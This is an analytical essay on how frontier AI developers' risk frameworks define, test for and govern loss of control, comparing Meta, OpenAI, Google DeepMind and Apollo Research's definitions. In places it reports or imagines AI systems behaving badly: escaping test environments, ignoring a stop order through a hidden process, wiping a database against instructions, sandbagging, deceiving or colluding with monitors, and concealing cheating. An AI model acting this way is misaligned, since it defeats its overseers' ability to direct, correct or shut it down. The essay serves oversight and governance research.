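# Loss of control in frontier AI developers' risk frameworks, and the problem of unforeseen risks

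## Frontier AI developers' risk frameworks and how they work

A risk framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it assesses in its most capable models, at what point it must act on them, and what it then does. These frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, a definition close to the one in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared these four companies' frameworks and Microsoft's with international risk management standards, and found that the frameworks had much the same structure: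 a short list of critical risks, thresholds for each, tests to show whether a model has crossed them, and rules about safeguards and release.

The frameworks deal only with catastrophes. Other company policies cover lesser harms and harms that build up slowly. The threshold for a catastrophe is partly a matter of choice. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with new laws in mind, covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

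### From company policies to legal duties

ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that developers should make further scaling depend on safety measures. Anthropic (2023) credits the group with inspiring its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which were loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials and set stricter requirements at each higher level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), also voluntary, followed on 18 December.

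On 21 May 2024, the UK government published a wider set of voluntary commitments, made by sixteen companies for the AI summit in Seoul. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to state the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. Meta wrote its first framework in line with these commitments.

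Developers then took on legal duties under the European Union's AI Act, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In August 2025, METR (2025) released a sample framework for a hypothetical developer that drew mainly on the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to meet the European and Californian requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

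Developers revise these frameworks often. Google DeepMind announced its third version, which covers a wider set of risks, on 22 September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Meta added a section on loss of control to its framework on 8 April 2026, the day it published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

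### From risk domain to deployment decision

If a new model writes code well, its developer wants to know whether it could help an attacker break into computer networks, and what to do if it could.

The developer asks this because cybersecurity is one of its risk domains, the named groups of catastrophic outcomes that it assesses. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has three: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control, which roughly means that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. OpenAI's May 2026 document has four, because it adds harmful manipulation. It also groups nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones. Both companies apply criteria before they add a risk to the list, such as whether the harm is plausible and severe. Ziosi and colleagues point out that general standards such as ISO 31000 contain procedures for finding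 risks but no list of them. AI developers mostly start with a list, and a risk that isn't on it goes through none of the later steps until somebody adds it. Meta holds workshops with experts to look for risks to add.

"Cyberattack" is too vague to test, so the developer builds a threat model, an account of how the AI model could cause or enable the harm. The threat model contains threat scenarios, each a single causal path specific enough to simulate. In one of Meta's scenarios, attackers compromise an organisation with ordinary defences to demand a ransom or steal its most valuable data. They get into the network, find the sensitive files, give themselves higher access rights, move from machine to machine and take the data out, using much less money or time than they would need without frontier AI.

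The developer uses that path to work out which capabilities the model would need. A capability is something a model can do, such as running an intrusion from start to finish without setting off alarms. A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as refusing a criminal request or complying with it. In the cyber scenario, capability is the first thing to measure because the attackers already intend to cause harm.

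A framework sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must apply safeguards or restrict development or deployment. Meta rates a model "moderate or lower" if it has relevant skills but could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario, and "high" if its deployment could. A model is "critical" if further development alone could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, or if deployment would uniquely enable one and no safeguard can prevent that in the planned setting. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly requires safeguards before deployment for a High capability, and during development as well for a Critical one. In the updated framework, the Critical tier for cyber capability includes a model that, with tools but no human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems.

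Ziosi and colleagues found that the thresholds in AI developers' frameworks are mostly qualitative, with little explanation of why they were set where they were. Deciding whether a model meets one therefore takes judgement. Aviation, by contrast, uses a numerical threshold of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It is also unclear whether the same level in two different domains represents the same amount of danger.

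The developer places a model on the scale by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Meta's cyber evaluations start with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a flaw in a single, barely defended target to find a hidden piece of text. The score is pass@10, the probability of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does not need to run harder tests.

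A pass@10 of 75% corresponds to about a 13% success rate per attempt if the challenges are all equally hard, since a model that solves a challenge with probability p in one attempt has a pass@10 of 1 − (1 − p)^10. This low bar makes sense for a first screen, which should catch any model that might be dangerous and can tolerate false alarms. Meta provisionally rates a model that reaches the bar as "high" risk and does not deploy it in the setting in question before completing more realistic tests. In one of these tests, the model has to take over a corporate network of many machines. In Meta's example, a model earns a "high" rating if it completes one such challenge within ten attempts without triggering an alert from the standard defences. Developers also use red teaming, in which people or automated systems act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from a model or bypass its safeguards.

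A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless testers tried hard to elicit it. Meta's testers therefore give the model suitable tools and ample computing resources, and may use a version that does not refuse requests. OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but also that it treats a one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. These positions are in tension, because a lower bound cannot rule out greater capability unless the developer leaves some room above it. To address this, OpenAI applies safety margins, and it has at times treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not exclude the possibility.

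Suppose the coding model is rated "high". The developer now needs safeguards (many frameworks call them mitigations), which are technical or organisational measures that make the harm less likely or less severe. To guard against network attackers, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, check customers' identities, limit how fast they can use the model, and monitor for abuse. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, because anyone who steals them can retrain the model to stop refusing. Meta matches its safeguard tests to the form of release, assuming an adversary who uses the best known prompting tricks when the model is behind an online interface, and one who can retrain the model when anyone can download its weights.

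Some risk remains even then, and the developer has to judge whether this residual risk is acceptable. Meta requires safeguards to bring the model down to the "moderate or lower" level. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Judging residual risk looks like the least rigorous part of the procedure. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the frameworks leave unclear how test results translate into the likelihood or severity of real-world harm. A verdict of "acceptable" therefore depends heavily on the judgement of whoever gives it.

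Company executives approve deployment. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve it, ask for more testing or demand more safeguards. The same two officials assign the model's risk level earlier in the process, though Meta's board oversees compliance. Their options have changed since 2025. Ziosi and colleagues list "stop development" among the outcomes in Meta's earlier framework, while version 2's entry for a critical model is "Develop with Mitigations". Version 2 still allows development to continue only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, so the practical difference depends on how strictly Meta interprets "acceptable".

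Developers often deploy a model internally, for use by their own staff and systems, before giving the public access, and some models never go beyond this stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

The steps don't have to happen in order either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026, preliminary results for Astra, a model still in development, were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Before reaching a final classification, the company tightened its safeguards with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also paused work on Astra that did not meet the new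 requirements. If OpenAI had waited for a final classification, it would have been developing a possibly critical model under weaker security.

### When the model is the source of the danger

The coding example involves a human attacker. The developer knows roughly what the attacker wants, and can work backwards from that goal to the skills the attacker lacks and the model might supply. The same is true of chemical and biological weapons. These are misuse domains. As early as 2023, Anthropic distinguished them from the risk that a model itself causes devastation by acting on its own, against its makers' intentions. Loss of control is a risk of this second kind.

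A break-in can belong to either kind. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts how OpenAI models, during a test of their cyber capabilities in July 2026, got out of an isolated environment and into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Cyber evaluations measure the skills involved. But no criminal had picked the target, and the public had no access to the versions of the models that OpenAI was testing.

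Most of the steps are harder when the risk doesn't involve an attacker. The developer has no attacker's goal to reason backwards from. Capability alone is also a weaker guide to risk, because a model that could evade its overseers is dangerous only if it tends to do so, or comes to, and that tendency may change with the situation. This makes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, a more serious problem. A model can also invalidate a cyber test by deliberately underperforming, but good behaviour under observation is already weak evidence of how a model behaves unobserved.

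Loss of control also calls for different safeguards than misuse does. Checking customers' identities does not prevent a model from causing harm without a customer's involvement, and withholding a model from the public does not stop its developer from using it internally. Meta expects catastrophic outcomes in its cyber and chemical and biological domains to come mostly through adversarial use of models it has released, but considers loss of control about equally likely in any type of deployment, including internal use.

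A procedure built around attackers may not work for loss of control just because a developer adds it to the list of risk domains. What does a developer commit to when it names loss of control as a risk domain? What do developers admit that their threat models may have missed? And what evidence would show that somebody will notice a missed risk in time to act?

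## What "loss of control" means

People who write about loss of control agree that, at its core, it means nobody can properly steer or stop an AI system any more. They disagree about whether the loss has to be permanent, and about whether it can happen with a system that obeys every instruction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes concerns that range from present-day risks to existential ones, and from a model that quickly copies itself out of its developer's computers to a slow decline in human influence. A developer that adds loss of control to its risk domains has to choose a definition from this range. That definition determines which events trigger its procedures.

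### The main definitions

- Meta uses the term when people have lost the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the real world, and "cannot feasibly regain" it. The definition stands in a footnote to its framework, and Meta expects to revisit it.
- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It has no condition about getting the ability back.
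- The International AI Safety Report of 2025, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has in mind general-purpose AI systems that nobody controls any longer, where people have "no clear path to regaining control".
- At the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, describe a hypothetical state. An AI system has departed so far from its authorised constraints that its human operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes".
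- A US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. They include acting against an instruction, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note, whereas the EU Code treats it as a risk to assess in advance. To report an incident, staff need a definition they can apply to an actual event, preferably on the day it happens, while a risk assessment can work with a description of something that might happen.

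Small wording choices change what these definitions cover. Only Meta's includes "contain", and only the Code's includes "reliably", which makes the Code's definition much easier to meet, because a model that follows 99 instructions out of 100 is arguably one that nobody can reliably direct. Both definitions list abilities joined by "or", and neither makes clear whether losing one of them is enough or whether people have to lose them all. If one is enough, a developer that can shut a model down but can't fully direct it has already lost control, but if people have to lose them all, a system that resists every correction is still under control as long as somebody can shut it down.

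The definitions also differ on whether loss of control has to cause harm. Meta's requires only the potential for significant impact. Meta reasons that a system outside human control would not always perform as intended, so catastrophic harm would eventually follow. Other definitions include the harm. Stix and colleagues quote one from the research organisation RAND in which the failure of oversight leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". They also found disagreement about how capable the AI has to be. Some writers consider only superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

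### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no common definition of loss of control in the AI literature. Definitions from older industries were not much help. In the car industry, the term can mean that a vehicle swerves away from the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, but also the loss of a radioactive source. So they proposed degrees of loss of control, based on how many people an event affects and how badly (severity), and on how hard it is to interrupt the harm (persistence).

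- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and that people can stop easily and cheaply. Apollo does not count it as loss of control.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. One of Apollo's examples is an AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and as permanent as an event can be. The main example is human extinction.

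Apollo based the boundaries between degrees of loss of control on published scenarios. It reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Of these, 12 were concrete enough to estimate the outcome in dollars. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more (about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation).

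They plotted the scenarios on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, on which a loss of *d* dollars scores

100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, the researchers' illustrative figure for an existential catastrophe, scores 100. The $1.4 billion line scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Eight scenarios fell in the Bounded range and four, all human extinction, in the Strict range. Since none fell below the line, the researchers concluded that "loss of control" does not refer to the smaller AI failures that already happen.

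That conclusion is weaker than the numbers make it look. People who write detailed scenarios about future AI mostly write about disasters, so a collection of such scenarios will contain few small events however loss of control is defined. Apollo's method also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its outcome is too uncertain to estimate its cost. The scenarios gave too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the chart, and every point lies on the diagonal. The chart therefore can't distinguish an expensive accident that people stop at once from a cheap one that nobody can stop, and that distinction matters a lot for a concept about control. The researchers call economic impact an imperfect proxy and don't claim that their boundaries are exact.

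### Four dimensions of disagreement

**Whether people can recover.** People who regain control within hours never lost it under Meta's definition or the International AI Safety Report's, but they may have under the Code's. An appendix to the Code says that harm being difficult or impossible to reverse can add to a systemic risk, but it doesn't treat this as essential.

Even the stricter wordings are open to interpretation. Stix and colleagues discuss a published scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline while the AI resists removal. They count this as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition because people had no *clear* path to regaining control, although they eventually regained it. Meta's "feasibly" probably allows a similar reading. While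 a loss of control is going on, nobody can confirm that it is permanent, only that no one has found a way to stop it yet.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control will most likely emerge gradually. They use Bengio's distinction between an active form, in which the AI system undermines human control, and a passive form, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The passive form has no obvious starting date. Stix and colleagues likewise warn of a "creeping problem", in which people have already lost control but the damage hasn't appeared yet.

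Meta's framework suits sudden events better than gradual ones. It covers a catastrophic outcome only if people feel the effects immediately or have no feasible remedy. Other company processes handle harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly repair. A gradual loss of control could in principle still qualify if it ended with no feasible remedy. Meta describes the gradual loss of human oversight capacity as a possible threat, but considers the available tests too immature to assess it.

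The Code defines loss of control in terms of a model, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define it in terms of an operator, and the International AI Safety Report defines it in terms of control by anyone at all. If thieves copy a model's weights and run it on their own computers, the developer can't shut that copy down, but the thieves can. The operator has lost control of the system, although the thieves still control it.

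Loss of control can also involve a whole society. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish loss of control *of* AI, in which a system gets past its safeguards, from loss of control *to* AI, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can't take them back. They compare this with the Soviet Union, where citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party. The political system also developed behaviour that none of its participants fully controlled, and its leaders maintained it mainly for its own sake. The comparison illustrates how the two kinds of loss can occur together, but it gives no evidence about how likely either is with AI, since Soviet institutions consisted of people.

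None of the five definitions requires an AI system to intend to escape. Bengio's active form explicitly includes systems that undermine control unintentionally. Russell attributes the danger to competence rather than malevolence, because a very capable system that pursues the wrong objective can do enormous harm without any hostility. The Code names deception and power-seeking only as examples of possible origins of the risk. Intent, or something that works like it, matters more when people try to respond, because a system pursuing an objective may look for a way around whatever blocks it, while a faulty program will usually stay stopped.

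### Misalignment, misuse, malfunction and containment failure

Misalignment means that a model's goals or behaviour differ from what people intended. It can cause loss of control, but a misaligned model that its developer can monitor, correct and switch off is still under control. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from what they call pure malfunctions, which they argue could trigger a loss of control even if researchers had completely solved alignment.

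In misuse, a person controls the model and directs it towards harm. Misuse is harder to distinguish from loss of control when that person can't regain control of the system. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, include an individual who deliberately unleashes a powerful system among the causes of loss of control. Such a case starts as misuse and later becomes loss of control, so a framework that puts each risk in exactly one domain may handle it badly.

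An ordinary malfunction is a failure that people can notice and stop. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite an order to make no changes. The damage was real, but the agent was easy to stop. They call this a Deviation. A malfunction becomes loss of control when people can no longer interrupt the harm. This depends little on how serious the original fault was, so even a trivial bug could lead to loss of control in a system that nobody can switch off.

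Containment failure is also narrower than loss of control. It means that a system gets past the boundary people set for it, for example by leaving its test environment or copying its own weights elsewhere. People may still be able to shut it down afterwards. They can also lose control of a system that never crosses that boundary, if they come to depend on it and no longer understand what it does. Meta lists containment as one of four abilities, but does not yet formally assess containment failure as an outcome.

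### Three illustrative cases

The following cases are constructed illustrations and not real incidents.

*The escaped test agent.* A developer tests an agent, an AI system that acts on its own, in an isolated environment. The agent finds a gap in the isolation, reaches the company's wider network, and reads some files there. Staff notice and shut it down within an hour.

A retailer lets an AI purchasing agent order its stock. A manager tells the agent to stop, and the control panel lists it as stopped. But the agent keeps ordering through a second process it had started earlier. Staff find out two days later from suppliers' invoices, and the bank blocks the payments.

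In a benefits office, an AI system drafts several thousand decisions on claims a day, and a dozen officials share the job of formally approving them. They have no time to read the files, and the colleagues who could decide claims without the system have left. The system follows its instructions. The office could switch it off, but claimants would then go unpaid for months while new staff learned the work.

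| Definition | Escaped test agent | Purchasing agent | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | No, because the bank could still block it | No, as long as retraining staff is feasible |
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | No, as long as a clear way back exists |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No | No, but close | No, because the system keeps to its constraints |
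| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stix and colleagues | No (Deviation) | No (Deviation) | Outside their method |

The purchasing agent ignored a stop order for two days while its operators believed it was off, yet under four of the six definitions this isn't loss of control, which is the most uncomfortable result in the table. Under Meta's definition and the International AI Safety Report's, it doesn't count because the bank could have blocked the agent's payments all along. But the operators had no reason to seek another way to stop the agent while they thought it was off, so the bank's power went unused for those two days. Anyone applying a definition based on what people are *able* to do must decide whether an ability counts when nobody knows they need it. The verdicts would change if the agent had opened accounts that nobody could find or freeze. Apollo's would remain Deviation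 on cost alone, because a retailer's unwanted stock would cost far less than $1.4 billion.

The Senate bill's list covers almost any misbehaviour by an AI system, but it doesn't cover the benefits office, where the system does nothing wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition has the same gap. It starts from a system departing from its authorised constraints, so it misses the passive and gradual loss of control *to* AI that their own report describes. The Code comes closest to covering the case, since officials who can't tell a good decision from a bad one can hardly direct the model reliably, although they can still shut it down. The answers under Meta's and the International AI Safety Report's definitions would change if every benefits office in the country had lost the same skills, because nobody would be left to do the retraining. Anyone applying a definition to one organisation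 at a time would notice that change only late.

### The case for a narrow definition and the case for a broad one

Stix and colleagues argue for a narrow definition. They fear that if every deleted database counts as a loss of control, officials will hear so many warnings that they come to regard the whole subject as speculative. A narrow definition also gives developers something definite to test for, because they can describe particular pathways to a severe outcome and check whether their model could follow them. Stix and colleagues would read even the EU Code narrowly, partly because published scenarios are all severe, though this is weak evidence, for the reasons given above. A better reason is that the Code classifies loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A mistaken purchase by one agent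 meets neither condition, but it could still be evidence of a systemic risk. The Code's wording concerns "risks from" losing the ability to direct a model, so a small event can show that a larger one is possible.

Under a narrow definition, a developer that waits for an event to prove severe and irreversible will recognise it too late to do much about it. No one can safely stage an irreversible loss of control as a test, so any test has to look for something earlier and milder. Apollo's researchers accept part of this, since they allow that some contained deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events.

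A broad definition addresses the timing problem. The escaped test agent did no damage, but a more capable agent with worse tendencies could have used the same gap. If the framework counts the escape as loss of control, someone has to investigate the gap. A broad definition can also cover gradual losses of control, which may never produce a single dramatic event that would meet a narrow definition.

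A definition this broad covers too many events. Read literally, the Senate bill's list includes a chatbot that answers in prose when a user has asked for a table. A developer with millions of users would record such events constantly and would need some other way to pick out the ones that matter, which the definition was supposed to do. A broad definition may also still miss gradual losses, as the benefits office case shows.

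Much of the disagreement comes from using one term for both how much control people have lost and how much harm has resulted. A developer could record these separately. For the purchasing agent, it would record that the stop order failed for two days, that nobody knew, that the bank's block worked and that the loss was small. Staff could then treat the incident as a serious control failure without calling it a catastrophe.

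Meta defines loss of control narrowly, but it tests for failures of particular control mechanisms, such as the ability to monitor a model in operation. These mechanisms can fail well before control is impossible to recover. If a model evaded its monitors for a week and was then caught, that would be a failure of the kind Meta assesses, but not a loss of control as Meta defines it.

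## What it takes for a risk to become a named domain

Before a developer can test a model for a risk, it has to decide whether the risk belongs in its framework. Meta and OpenAI both publish criteria for that decision. Their criteria are very similar, and OpenAI credits an earlier version of Meta's framework as an influence.

### The entry criteria

Meta seeks to include risks that meet four criteria at once:

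- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway to the catastrophe, and to define at least one threat scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using existing tools but no general-purpose AI.
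- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the effects at once, or can't avert them because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for making a risk a named domain. Four match Meta's, except that they use "severe" instead of "catastrophic" and define severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The fifth is that the risk must be measurable, meaning that the company can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm.

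OpenAI's and Meta's lists differ less than the number of criteria in each suggests. OpenAI's plausibility criterion requires only a causal pathway, whereas Meta's also requires a scenario that testers can simulate, so it includes part of what OpenAI lists separately as measurability.

OpenAI has used its criteria to remove risks as well as to add them. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework because the harms did not meet its definition of severe, and argued that many of them need societal solutions. It also downgraded nuclear and radiological weapons, though for reasons other than severity. It cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, and noted that the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

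Loss of control easily meets some of these criteria. It is net new by definition, since it can't happen without an AI system. It also meets the last criterion, because Meta defines loss of control as occurring only when people can't feasibly regain it.

The plausibility criterion is harder to meet because Meta accepts that many of the harms that could follow from a loss of control may not be foreseeable, so it can't describe a path to each one that could be simulated. It lists failures of control mechanisms instead, because many paths to catastrophe would have to pass through one of a few such failures. But a failure such as losing the ability to monitor a model is not yet a devastating outcome. The listed failures count as catastrophic only because Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. Meta stretched its criteria to include loss of control. That seems better than leaving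 it out, but it means that the decision didn't rest on the criteria alone.

### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI divides the capabilities it monitors into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. A Tracked Category meets all five criteria. OpenAI measures it for every deployment the framework covers and attaches safeguards to a High and a Critical threshold. In April 2025 there were three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself.

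A Research Category fails at least one criterion but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI undertakes to develop the threat model, work on ways to measure the capability, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It lists five:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging means performing differently in tests than under real conditions, so that the tests mislead.
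- Autonomous replication and adaptation covers surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it, and planting weaknesses in safeguard code.
- Nuclear and radiological capabilities make up the last category.

All but the last are parts of what other developers call loss of control. OpenAI's framework has no category of that name. Its 2023 version had a category called "model autonomy", which OpenAI split into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication. Of these three, OpenAI tracks only self-improvement, on the grounds that the threat models for the other two were not mature enough.

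OpenAI lists "potential" responses for its Research Categories. For nuclear and radiological capabilities, the response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. None of the other four categories requires safeguards by itself, but a result in one of them can change what OpenAI requires of a model that has crossed a threshold elsewhere. For example, if a model is High in cybersecurity and also tends to undermine safeguards, the case for its safeguards has to hold up despite that behaviour. Under the framework as written, a model that was very good at evading its overseers but stayed below High in all three Tracked Categories would trigger no safeguards. Such a model is perhaps unlikely, because evading overseers takes some of the same skills as hacking.

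Most of the protection against loss of control falls under cybersecurity. OpenAI reasons that an autonomous model that can get past isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. It therefore requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment of any model rated High in cybersecurity.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the revision, points out that no other category clearly triggers those safeguards. A High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls, although a model that does much of a company's research would have many chances to interfere with that research. The critique also says that the standard for safeguards has little content. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which would be the right standard for any capability, however dangerous,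 and doesn't specify how sure it must be that they do.

### How developers place loss of control

OpenAI's other framework, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, does name loss of control as a domain and divides it into three tiers. A tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow situations where the prompt pushes it to. A tier 2 model broadly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control.

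OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds" for making decisions, but doesn't say this about its loss of control tiers. The loss of control tiers also combine competence and stealth, though a model can have one without the other. A model might do a world expert's work and still reveal every plan in its written reasoning, which would put its competence in tier 3 and its stealth in tier 1. The framework has no rule for rating such a model.

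None of the loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has its own safeguard or by itself requires the company to halt development. They fall under OpenAI's general rule of not deploying a model while the residual risk is above an acceptable level. The Preparedness Framework can require a halt but has no loss-of-control category, even though OpenAI regards it as the foundation of its approach.

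Google DeepMind approaches loss of control through misalignment. When Flynn, King and Dragan announced the third version of its framework in September 2025, they described a future in which misaligned models interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. An earlier version took an exploratory approach based on instrumental reasoning, meaning a model's ability to work out steps, including deceptive ones, that would help it reach a goal. A model reaches the relevant level when Google DeepMind can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. The third version added procedures for models that could accelerate AI research to a destabilising degree. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy (2.2, from May 2025) also used research ability as the trigger. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company,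 Anthropic had to document its case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

| Framework | Name used | Threshold | Required response | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Loss of control, as a full domain | Moderate or lower, high, critical, as in its other domains | Safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower, before deployment (high) or further development (critical) | Public report with each closed or open release; summaries on internal use to authorities, as appropriate |
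| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | None; self-improvement is tracked and four related capabilities are under research | High and Critical for self-improvement only | Security controls at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Public results for Tracked Categories; summaries for Research Categories where feasible |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | No deployment while residual risk is too high | Includes reporting incidents to authorities where the law requires it |
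| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Misalignment | Levels for AI research ability; exploratory levels for instrumental reasoning | Review of a safety case before external launch, and before large internal deployment at the AI research levels | Aims to inform governments of an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

The frameworks differ most in what the threshold measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind rate how capable the model is, whereas Meta asks whether the model could contribute substantially to the failure of a control mechanism. A very capable model with strong monitoring might reach a high tier at OpenAI. It could also rate high at Meta, which assesses models before safeguards, but Meta's testers come closer to asking what matters, which is whether control would fail.

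Public reporting is tied mainly to public release. Meta expects the reports it publishes with a release to include tests of how controllable a model is, behaviours such as scheming that training may have encouraged, and any change in training that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. It will also publish a description of how its models should behave, including accepting shutdown, and report how well they adhere to it. But Meta considers loss of control about as likely in internal use as after release. It regularly assesses the catastrophic risks of internal use and gives authorities a summary as appropriate. The public therefore learns least about internal use, where loss of control differs most from misuse.

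OpenAI has partly filled this gap outside both of its frameworks. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company began publishing regular reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour on 16 September 2026, starting with six cases. In one case, during training, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. The main advantage of these reports is that they can cover a behaviour whether or not it belongs to a Tracked Category. OpenAI warned that they describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs.

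### The revision OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as rewriting the whole rulebook, which goes further than OpenAI's wording.

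No new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Safety* page for October and early November has an updated description of intended model behaviour and a post on detecting misalignment, but no new framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the documentation that should exist before a frontier training run continues. At the time, the company was still working on a framework to codify these guidelines.

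In the meantime, OpenAI used the 2025 version for a decision it didn't fully cover. That version left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and described the safeguards that such capabilities require. Those safeguards may well be good, but a developer that writes the requirements after it has the model knows how much each one will burden it.

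### What the law requires

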